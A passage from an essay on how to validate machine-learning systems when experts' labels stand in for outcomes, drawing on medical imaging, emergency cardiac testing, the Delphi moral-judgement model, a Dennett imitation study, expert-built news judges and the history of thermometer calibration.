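Researchers can also use patients' reports to check a system after training. *Deep learning based phenotyping of medical images improves power for gene discovery* (2023) describes a model that matched clinicians at detecting osteoarthritis in another kind of knee scan. It found 1,931 more cases than the health records contained. People it classified as having the disease reported more severe and longer-lasting knee pain than those it did not. A second model measured the width of the joint space instead of answering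 yes or no, and its measurements led to roughly ten times as many genetic associations. Carnap would have seen this as a reason to prefer a numerical concept, however well it agreed with clinicians' verdicts.

### Heart attacks in untested patients

When a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain and nausea, a doctor must decide whether to test for a new blockage in the arteries of the heart. The definitive test requires a cardiologist to insert an instrument into the arteries, costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries some risk. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a working paper revised in 2023, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examine 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict test results from what was on record when each patient arrived, then looked at patients for whom the model's predictions conflicted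 with the doctors' decisions.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer first had to decide what would count as a heart attack in the data. Obermeyer (2023) treats this as a question about which recorded variable the system predicts, in his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. Hospitals record a blood test for damaged heart muscle and the heart's electrical activity on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but neither measures the blockage itself. They counted a test as positive if the patient had a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery within ten days of the visit. This outcome therefore still depends partly on a doctor's judgement.

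The results are fairly easy to interpret for patients who had the test. About 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. If a year of life is worth $150,000, 62% of the tests cost more than they were worth.

Untested patients are a harder problem, because nobody knows what their tests would have shown and doctors do not choose whom to test at random. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records. The doctor tests the 40 who look ill, and 20 of them have a blockage. The other 60 look well, and only 3 of them have one. A model trained on the tested patients will give this record a risk of 50%, and so will predict 30 blockages among the 60 untested patients. Anyone who relied on the model would conclude that the doctor had missed 30 blockages, when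 she had missed 3.

The hospital's data contained a similar distortion. In the group held back from training, doctors had found 266 blockages, but the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients, a number Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. Where an ECG was available, adding it to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, which suggests that the doctors had been using information the model lacked.

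For this reason, they used the model only to pick out groups of patients and judged the doctors' decisions by what happened to those groups afterwards. Within 30 days, 1.1% of eligible untested patients had a serious heart problem or died. The usual guidelines recommend that doctors consider a test when this risk reaches 2%. In the small group with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 15.6%, and 3.3% died.

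Among high-risk untested patients who had no ECG, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Even if the doctors knew that these patients were at risk but thought them too frail for treatment, they should have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps guide other care.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing shifts. Staff on some shifts tested more patients than staff on others, and patients could not choose who would be on duty. Among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference. The doctors seem to have tested many people who did not need it while overlooking others who did.

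This argument assumes that shifts affected patients' survival only through testing and that the patients were similar. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found only very small differences between the patients they compared, but they could check only what was on record. They are also much surer that doctors tested too few high-risk patients than of how many such patients doctors missed. Depending on the assumptions, the additional tests needed range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors did. A national sample of older patients' insurance claims showed the same two kinds of error, though the claims contained much less medical detail.

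A system trained to reproduce the doctors' decisions about testing could have learned both kinds of error. The doctors seem to have relied on too few variables. A model with 49 variables predicted their decisions best, whereas the best model of the test results needed 224. They gave roughly suitable weights to most of the 49, but too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. Dawes, by contrast, found that very simple rules were more accurate than experts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the difference may be due to modern statistical tools, which can make better use of complex data.

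### When experience makes experts reliable

It would be useful to know in advance which experts' labels can take the place of outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for people to predict, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities through practice with feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure, and they mostly agreed even though they had expected not to.

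An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict their performance. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. A good reputation is not enough either. Kahneman and Klein say researchers in Klein's field most often identify experts by asking their peers, though they also want evidence that the peers' opinion reflects successful performance. Developers do not provide that evidence by listing their labellers' qualifications and years of experience.

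Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are a more encouraging example. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses saw many babies and could learn from later blood tests whether they had been right.

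Many doctors get feedback on only some of their judgements. A radiologist who asks a woman to come back after a mammogram may soon hear the result of a biopsy. If the radiologist overlooks a tumour, she may not find out for years, or ever. An emergency doctor sees the results of the tests she orders, but may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. So doctors often get no feedback on the cases that are missing from the researchers' data.

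| Judgement | Feedback experts can get | What their labels can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Infection in a newborn | Blood tests, fairly soon | Possibly the blood test, after a check on a sample of babies |
| Cancer on a mammogram | Biopsies for suspicious scans, slow or no feedback on the rest | Not the follow-up of women whose scans looked clear |
| Blocked artery of the heart | Results for tested patients, often none for the others | Not the follow-up of untested patients |
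| Bone age | Mainly colleagues' opinions | Another radiologist's reading |

But feedback does not guarantee good judgement. The emergency doctors saw the results of their unnecessary tests and kept ordering them, perhaps partly because hospitals earn money from testing. Developers who want to rely on experts' labels should therefore compare some of them with outcomes first, even where both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to hold. The sample has to include cases in which the experts saw nothing wrong. For mammograms, this means following women with apparently clear scans for at least a year. That is a long time for a developer to wait, but it costs much less than following every woman in the training set.

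## Moral, philosophical and editorial judgement, where no outcome decides

Doctors can check a clear mammogram by following up the patient, but no later test exists for a moral verdict, a philosopher's answer about free will, or an editor's view that a news report is neutral. Developers have still built systems that imitate such judgements, and have had to assess them by asking more people.

### Delphi's moral verdicts

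*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. The researchers took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

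Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of situations that were not in its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. A judgement counted as correct if it agreed with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Asking ordinary people is defensible because it is unclear who the experts on everyday morality would be, but it matters which people are asked. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that all the collections behind Delphi took at least some of their situations from the discussion site Reddit. Three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Where demographics were recorded, the crowdworkers were overwhelmingly white and American.

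In an earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues explain that three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's free-form answers was plausible. This scoring was lenient in that two opposite answers can both be plausible. Delphi's answer was that it's okay to ignore a friend's phone call during working hours, but many people would also accept "it's rude", so either answer might have counted as correct.

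Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* is misleadingly titled, because few of the situations Delphi judged are dilemmas. Jiang and colleagues themselves distinguish the everyday situations that Delphi specialises in from the real-life dilemmas that other researchers studied later.

Delphi also makes mistakes that few people would defend. Its developers admit that it struggles with unlawful actions, and Discover quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Some of its verdicts aren't about morality. It rates drinking soy milk as "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is sound medical advice, but drinking it would not be immoral.

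The public found more problems after a demonstration opened online in October 2021. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) recount in *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* that people began posting Delphi's answers on social media almost immediately. They report that Delphi's verdicts mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups that supplied its labels, and they question whether this is desirable. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's performance on the public's questions "surprisingly good, yet unsurprisingly biased".

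### Weighing an ox

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's moral verdicts does not lead to a correct answer the way averaging guesses of a weight can. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight because the random errors largely cancelled out. Talat and colleagues think that moral questions have no single answer that could be confirmed, as a scale can confirm an ox's weight, and that treating the two alike is a category error. They add that the majority's view may be a prejudice. For example, most people in parts of Europe are hostile to Roma, and many Americans once accepted slavery.

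These two arguments are hard to combine. If nothing makes a moral verdict right or wrong, how could the people who accepted slavery have been mistaken? If they were mistaken, then judging a moral question is more like guessing the ox's weight than Talat and colleagues allow, and averaging fails because people share an error. Talat and colleagues could reply that people form moral standards through debate, and can use a later standard to condemn an earlier one without any independent measurement to confirm it. On either view, a high score doesn't show that Delphi's verdicts are right. As Talat and colleagues say, a system like this can at best mimic the judgements that the population supplying its labels held at the time.

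Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as descriptive: it predicts how people judge actions and does not prescribe how they should. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that outputs "It's wrong" is prescribing something, whatever its developers intended. They add that nobody can argue with the program or hold it responsible, and they fear that people who rely on it will stop debating moral questions. For these reasons they call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

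In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues, who include a philosopher, respond by appealing to John Rawls. Rawls thought that moral inquiry has to work in both directions, sometimes changing a theory to fit people's moral judgements and sometimes giving up a widely held judgement because it conflicts with the requirements of justice. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is a first step and covers only the part that starts from people's judgements. They also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and that regulation and human supervision are not enough to prevent harm. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions.

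Anyone who appeals to Rawls concedes much of the criticism, because something other than the crowd's verdicts must then correct them, which an agreement score cannot do. Rawls also wanted considered judgements, made calmly and with no stake in the answer, and a crowdworker's quick vote may not be one.

Both sides of the dispute about description have a point. "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" is a prediction that anyone could check with a survey, and Delphi's score is reasonable evidence for predictions of that kind. Kane's account of validity allows this sort of modest interpretation. But Delphi's actual output was "It's rude", which doesn't mention crowdworkers. The website warned people not to use the output as advice, although this helps only if they heed the warning.

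### Picking out the real Dennett

Delphi's developers wanted verdicts that most people would accept. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, instead imitated one expert, the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They trained GPT-3 further on his works, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

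The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected 80%, and guessing would have given 20%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, but the 98 ordinary participants, who were asked to find the answer by an "actual human philosopher", did little better than chance. If the researchers had tested only ordinary participants, the imitation would have seemed almost perfect.

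Some of the experts' correct answers were probably lucky. Suppose that an expert recognises Dennett's answer on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k) × 0.2 = 0.51

which makes k about 0.39. This is a simplification, since an expert may be able to rule out some answers without recognising the right one. On two of the ten questions, one about robots and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

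Dennett wrote one of the answers, so the experts could be scored on whether they identified it, but that score doesn't measure the quality of the answers. An answer can sound like Dennett but misstate his view, or state his view correctly when that view is false. Dennett held that people can have the kinds of free will worth wanting even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and many philosophers disagree. A perfect imitation of Dennett would be right about free will only if he was. If the model had found a serious flaw in his argument, the experts would probably have rejected its answer at once, because Dennett would not have written it.

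Dennett's own reaction is better evidence of whether the model stated his views correctly. He later said that most of its answers were pretty good, a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and he would accept some of the best unchanged. But this shows only that the model sometimes stated Dennett's philosophy correctly, which even someone who rejects that philosophy could accept.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues caution that this was not a Turing test, because the experts could not question the machine. They think that experts who could ask follow-up questions would soon have noticed something wrong. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the 51% is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

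### Written standards for news

Neither Delphi nor the Dennett model has a written standard that anyone could inspect. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a method that produces one. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds automated judges, programs that assess the output of other AI systems. They tested the method on AI answers to questions about the news.

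They began by spending several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in several fields, such as former intelligence directors. Interviewers asked the experts to assess AI output, explain their reasoning, and say what they had noticed and what would have changed their verdicts. They adapted the technique from Gary Klein's research.

A small internal group then turned the transcripts into written standards. One standard classifies each source an answer cites as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. Another flags outlets under state control, such as RT and Xinhua, but not publicly funded outlets that are editorially independent, such as the BBC. A formula combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 for each answer.

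The experts defined neutrality with a flowchart that starts with what the user asked. If a question rests on a false premise, a neutral answer has to correct it. If the user asks for the case for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing does not. An editor who expects every political answer to mention both sides would disagree. Goldfarb and colleagues say they don't claim to have the only or best definition.

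Other experts then apply the standards to AI answers without seeing each other's verdicts. If alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is below 0.67, senior experts look for unclear rules and revise them. A senior expert settles disagreements about particular answers. A larger group considers deeper disagreements, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", and takes a majority vote if it cannot agree. After that the standards stay fixed, and engineers adjust the automated judge until its agreement with the labels stops improving or roughly matches the experts' agreement with each other.

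The judge then has to score above 0.70 on a measure called F1, using answers set aside for testing. For a yes-or-no label such as "state-controlled", precision is the share of the sources flagged by the judge that the experts also flagged. Recall is the share of the sources flagged by the experts that the judge also flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts flag 12 outlets as state-controlled and the judge flags 10, including 8 of the experts' 12. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. This judge would pass, although it missed a third of the outlets the experts flagged.

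Researchers can also calculate F1 with "not state-controlled" as the label to find, then average the scores across categories. They can weight each category by its number of cases or count every category equally.

| Standard | Alpha between two experts (95% range) | F1, weighted by cases | F1, categories equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
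| Neutral or not | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The judge passed on all four standards, while the experts fell just short on political lean. Type of source is the only standard whose whole range lies above 0.67. The test sets had only about 100 to 160 cases each.

Goldfarb and colleagues' headline figures are weighted by cases, which can overstate a judge's performance when one category is rare. If experts flag 10% of sources, a program that never flags anything has a weighted F1 of about 0.85, well above the threshold, but its F1 is only 0.47 when the categories count equally. The actual judge scored 0.95 with the categories counted equally, so it can clearly recognise state-controlled outlets as the experts define them.

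### What the news results support

The tests measured whether a program can apply a written standard as experts do, and the results are good by that measure. The two experts who labelled the sources had not helped to write the standards, so their agreement is evidence that newcomers can follow the standards. But the developers kept revising the rules until experts applied them alike, so the revision helped to produce the agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that a rule correctly identifies neutral answers. A rule that called an answer neutral if it had an even number of words would get almost perfect agreement, and a program could apply it flawlessly.

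Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge of sources with two that AI coding agents built without the experts' standards or labels. Their own judge was much better at finding sources the experts considered bad, with a kappa of 0.79 against 0.30 and 0.03. They conclude that a capable model cannot recover experts' standards without guidance. That is believable, but the comparison is a weak test of whether the experts' standards are good. Those standards counted commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad, and nobody had told the other two judges this. An experienced journalist with different standards might also have scored badly.

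Even the expert-guided judge, which labelled individual sources well, did less well on whole answers. Its scores for an answer's sources had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. The answers may have been too similar in quality to rank reliably, as happened with the research plans that Yao and colleagues studied. Someone who wants to know which of two AI answers has better sources should still be cautious about relying on this judge.

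Forum AI designed the standards, recruited the experts, built the judge and ran the tests. Goldfarb and colleagues write that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and the same concern applies to Forum AI's tests of its own judge. Goldfarb and colleagues don't publish their test sets, so that AI companies can't tune models to the tests, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

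Goldfarb and colleagues defend their reliance on experts by citing Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a regular environment and practice with feedback, and suggest that the evaluation of sensitive content may meet them. But an editor's feedback on whether a report was neutral comes from colleagues and angry readers. From them she can learn what her profession considers neutral, much as radiologists learn to read bone age from one another. That would explain why editors agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth, and leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

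### Checks that need no outcome

Where no outcome can settle a judgement, testers can still get some evidence about a system by checking its verdicts for contradictions. They can give it pairs of cases that deserve the same verdict. For example, if a system classes reading a brother's diary as wrong, it should class reading a sister's diary as wrong too.

This check can reveal errors even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 such pairs and contradicts itself on 12 of them. If the correct standard treats both cases in each pair alike, at least one verdict in each of those 12 pairs must be wrong, which is at least 6% of the 200 verdicts. But a system that answers "It's okay" to everything would never contradict itself, even if every one of its verdicts were wrong.

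People also have to decide which cases are equivalent. Nautilus, a science magazine, points out that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. The two ratings look contradictory, but someone could reply that a cyborg is still partly human.

A related check changes only something that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of the questions or a person's name. For the news judge, testers could swap the political parties in a question and its answer and see whether the verdict on neutrality changes. Forum AI's test questions already include pairs with opposite political slants. Such checks can reveal that a system is reacting to a name or a phrase, but they will miss a mistaken principle that it applies to everyone alike. Testers also need to know which details are irrelevant. Being in a hurry should not affect whether a driver may run a red light,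 but taking a dying passenger to hospital might.

Human experts might fail some of these checks too, since question order affected people's answers in the surveys about intentional side effects. It would be useful to give the experts the same pairs, because a system that contradicts itself less often than they do has an advantage that does not depend on their verdicts.

Experts' reactions to a system's reasons are another source of evidence. An expert who disagrees with a verdict can read the argument for it, look for false premises and missing considerations, and decide whether to change her mind. This might uncover something every expert had overlooked, which no comparison with their original verdicts could do. Experts can't do this when Delphi answers only "It's wrong", because there is no argument to read. The news standards make it easier, since a reader can follow the flowchart to the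 rule that decided the case, though she may still reject the rule.

Experts may, however, change their minds because an argument is well written. To test for this, researchers could show some experts the system's reasons for its verdict and others equally polished reasons for the opposite verdict. If both groups changed their minds equally often, the changes would show only that the writing was persuasive. The system's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. In that case a good argument can still support the verdict, but it is poor evidence of how the system will judge the next case.

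Researchers can also consult experts from other schools. Dennett's critics could judge whether the model's answers are good philosophy, and editors outside the United States could apply their own idea of neutrality to the news answers. A verdict shared by people with different training and loyalties is less likely to reflect one school's habits. Forum AI seeks some of this benefit by using experts from several professions and a bipartisan advisory board. But a board balanced between the two main American parties can still share assumptions that few people elsewhere hold, and all schools may share a mistake. Rejection by another school does not show that a verdict is wrong, either, and a system that gave only answers every school accepted would often have to be vague.

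### When experts are divided or all mistaken

When experts disagree, a system's agreement score depends on who is on the panel. Suppose two schools of ethics agree on 800 of 1,000 cases and give opposite verdicts on the other 200. The panel has three members from school A and two from school B, and the majority decides each label. A system that always follows school A scores 100%, and one that always follows school B scores 80%. If someone from school B replaces a member from school A, the scores swap.

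Leaving out the 200 disputed cases would give both systems 100%, but that score would not cover the questions people are most likely to want help with. Reporting how often each system agrees with each school is more informative. Readers could then see that one system follows school A and the other school B. They would still have to decide which school to follow, or whether to follow either.

Cases in which all the experts are mistaken are even harder to recognise, because nothing in the labels marks them. Suppose the experts agree on all 1,000 cases but are wrong about 50. A system that gets every case right agrees with them on 95% of cases. So does one that copies the experts except for 50 careless errors on other cases, and so does one that judges 50 cases by a prejudice the experts do not share.

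Checks on equivalent cases would probably expose the careless system, because careless errors tend to contradict verdicts on similar cases. Changing a person's ethnic group in the descriptions could expose the prejudiced one, as long as the testers believe ethnicity should make no difference. In a society that accepted slavery, many learned people would have said it should. They would have accepted a system that gave different verdicts for different races, and might have reported one that treated everyone alike as defective.

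## When disagreement with experts is an error and when it is an improvement

Experts who reported a fair system as defective would have correctly noticed that it disagreed with them but misidentified the reason. An agreement score counts all disagreements alike, but a disagreement can come from a fault in the system, a slip by the expert, an error experts share, a case the concept leaves open, or a deliberate revision of the concept. Each cause takes different evidence to recognise.

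### Sorting the disagreements

| Source of the disagreement | Evidence for it | Does it vindicate a learned system? | Does it vindicate an explicit rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the system or rule | The answer changes with an irrelevant detail, or conflicts with facts that nobody disputes | No | No |
| Slip by the expert | She gives a different verdict when she sees the case again | Yes | Yes |
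| Error that experts share | An outcome or an independent method contradicts them all | Yes, but a system trained only on their labels will usually repeat the error | Yes, if the rule uses facts they overlooked |
| Open case | Experts who know all the facts still disagree, or accept either verdict | No, since its answer is no better than theirs | No, but people can use the rule to settle the case by decision |
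| Deliberate revision | Someone states a purpose, and the new boundary serves it better | Only after people examine the boundary and adopt it | Yes |

A fault is easiest to establish when a system's answer changes for no good reason, for instance when a program calls a scan malignant, then healthy after someone trims a blank margin. An explicit rule can also be faulty, such as a definition of fish that excludes tuna because they are warm-bodied.

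Showing experts the disputed cases again will reveal many of their slips, but researchers also need to recheck cases where the system and the labels agreed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans are labelled wrongly, and that the system is also wrong on 100 scans, including 50 of the mislabelled ones. The system and the labels then disagree on 100 scans. If the developers look up biopsy results only for those 100, they will find that the system was right on 50 of them, and correcting those labels will raise its score from 90% to 95%. That score is too high, since the system's accuracy is still 90% and the developers never checked the 50 scans where the system and the label were both wrong.

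Having experts look at a case again doesn't reveal an error they all share. Revealing it takes evidence from outside their judgement, such as a biopsy. A program also needs such evidence to avoid the error reliably, so it mattered that one network learned from patients' knee pain and not from radiologists' grades alone.

Experts still disagree about open cases when they have more time and more facts. This distinguishes open cases from slips, which can look similar because experts disagree about them too. When astronomers found more bodies beyond Neptune, they could call them planets or refuse to without making a mistake. If a program has to answer yes or no in such a case, neither answer is an error or an improvement.

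Somebody has to propose a revision to a concept. Zoologists could say what they gained by excluding whales from the fish. A classifier might also exclude whales, perhaps because it had learned to reject very large animals. Its answers about whales would not be enough to show whether it had made a lucky error or drawn a useful boundary. People could notice the pattern, test it and adopt it, but then they would be the ones revising the concept.

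Shared errors and revisions are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the system or rule departs from every expert in the same way. It helps to ask whether the two sides could agree on an observation that would show who is right. A biopsy can settle a disagreement about a tumour, but dissection cannot settle whether a whale should count as a fish. Sometimes nobody can say in advance what such an observation would be. When people first compared thermometers with their own sense of heat, they had no independent way to check which was right.

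### How the thermometer came to overrule the hand

If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, which is a thermometer without a numbered scale, shows that the lukewarm water is equally warm throughout. People now say that their hands misled them, even though they first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt warmer. How could touch justify trusting an instrument that sometimes contradicts it?

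According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, Chang holds that a new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one, but not everywhere. He calls this the principle of respect. People start by giving some weight to sensation without treating it as the final authority.

The example of the two hands also shows why it was reasonable to trust the instrument over the senses. The same water feels different to each hand, so anyone can tell that something has gone wrong without trusting a thermoscope. In a passage Justus quotes, Carnap says that people have become used to letting the scientific concept override the everyday one wherever the two conflict. This is true of temperature, but only for some purposes. Someone who finds a room cold is not mistaken just because the thermometer reads 21°C.

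To put numbers on a thermoscope, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. Boiling water seemed better, but investigators using thermometers found that its temperature varied. Jean-André De Luc, who published his results in 1772, spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of his water, which then boiled at 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one.

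Thermometers that relied on boiling water thus helped to show that boiling water was an imperfect standard. Investigators could keep using it because they learned which conditions to control. Chang adds that they were lucky, since ordinary water contains enough dissolved air to boil normally.

### Regnault's test

Fixed points settle only two readings. If makers mark 0 and 100 on thermometers filled with different liquids and divide the space between the marks evenly, the thermometers disagree in the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To find out which is right, people would have to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but they cannot measure that without a thermometer that already gives the right temperature. Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law, because the measurement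 depends on a law that people cannot test without the measurement.

De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by calculation. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated how warm each mixture should be, and compared his thermometers' readings with those figures. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a mixture he calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use until somebody had settled whether that was true.

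In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked a more modest question, which required almost no theory of heat. Do thermometers of the same type agree with each other? He assumed that a real temperature has only one value in a given situation, so if two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong. The NYU notes reproduce some of his results, in degrees Celsius:

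| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The readings of a mercury thermometer depended on the kind of glass that held the mercury. But in Regnault's comparison, which went up to about 340°C, two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C, so he chose air for high temperatures.

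Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct, only more consistent than its rivals. Thermometers all stuck at 20°C would agree perfectly. Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read up to 3°C lower than the air thermometer, so the choice of gas mattered. Chang points out that the test would have been inconclusive if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with one another, or if no type had been consistent. Mapping Ignorance also notes that Regnault could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

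### Correcting a measure with its own results

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they may suspect is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. He compares this to looking through his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to find the scratches.

The NYU notes illustrate the idea with a problem that Daniel Fahrenheit faced. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids, but the vessel itself warmed or cooled the mixture. The vessel would do no harm if it started at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find out. Chang suggests starting with a guess and repeating the experiment, each time with the vessel at the temperature last measured. Suppose that the mixture would be at 40°C without the vessel's influence and that the vessel contributes a fifth of the result.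 These figures are invented. Then

reading = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × starting temperature of the vessel

If the vessel starts at 50°C, the thermometer reads 42°C. Setting the vessel to 42°C gives a reading of 40.4°C, and setting it to 40.4°C gives 40.08°C. The readings approach 40°C although the first guess was wrong and nobody knew the correct temperature. But repetition removes only the error the procedure was designed to remove. If the thermometer always read 2 degrees too high, the readings would approach 42°C instead.

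Theory later provided another check on thermometers. William Thomson wanted a concept of temperature that did not depend on any particular thermometer, and according to the NYU notes, his work goes back to Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that Thomson and James Joule then established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale. Regnault did not have this theoretical support when he published in 1847.

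Agreement between measures is weak evidence if people have adjusted the measures to fit each other. Jalloh, who writes about the calibration of pressure gauges, warns that relying on agreement alone risks an error that runs through the whole system. Agreement is more persuasive in Chang's account of the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns by how much clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks that each of the methods used by Wedgwood's critics was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. One method used the time a hot object took to cool, and another used the expansion of air. Methods that depend on such different processes are less likely to go wrong in the same way.

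### What would give a learned system the same authority

A learned system that people allow to overrule experts should at least agree with them on most clear cases. Otherwise there is little reason to think that it measures what they had in mind. Many developers check only for this agreement, but it was not enough to justify trusting thermometers over people's own sense of hot and cold.

Developers could adapt Regnault's test by training several systems separately and checking whether they agree, especially on cases where they disagree with the experts. Agreement between networks trained on the same labels is weak evidence because they may share the same faults, as mercury thermometers made from one batch of glass may. Regnault's comparisons were informative because he varied the glass and the density of the air. Developers could likewise vary factors such as the panel of labellers, the hospital's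 scanner and the design of the network. If systems trained on different panels all classify a scan as malignant when the panels judge it healthy, that classification is harder to dismiss as a fault.

It also helps to know why the experts go wrong where they do. With the lukewarm water, the explanation is easy to test, because both hands will agree once they have adjusted. If radiologists overlook tumours that lie behind the heart, a scan from a different angle should show the tumours they missed. Without such an explanation, the system may just as easily have learned something irrelevant.

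The system's output should also be related to things other than its labels. The knee network met this standard fairly well, since its predictions were related to patients' pain at follow-up. Developers do not need a complete theory, and Regnault did not have one either. Ohnesorge (2023) observes in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement* that scientists sometimes give measurements special authority without agreeing on a theory of the quantity they measure.

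But the knee network would probably fail Regnault's test. A version trained without Black patients accounted for much less of the racial gap in pain than versions with mixed training sets. The choice of patients thus affected the network's readings, much as the choice of glass affected those of the mercury thermometers.

A system can earn authority only in the conditions in which people have tested it. Potters could learn nothing about the heat of a kiln from Regnault's comparisons, and good results on adults' scans are little reason to trust a system with children's scans.

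For some constructs, repeated correction may never produce a single accepted measure. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. If so, a questionnaire or a program could be more consistent than the people it assesses, but we could not use it to overrule them about what makes their lives good. The same is probably true of many moral verdicts.

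### Can a learned system be an explicatum?

If a network did meet these conditions, there would be a reasonable case for doctors to go further and let it define the concept, so that "severe osteoarthritis" simply meant a score above 0.7 from that network. Once engineers fix the network's values and remove any random element, it gives the same score for the same image every time, which no radiologist does. Its scores may also support new generalisations, as joint-space measurements did when they led to many more genetic associations. Carnap's method does not clearly rule this out either, since he did not insist on a definition and later relaxed his demand for exactness.

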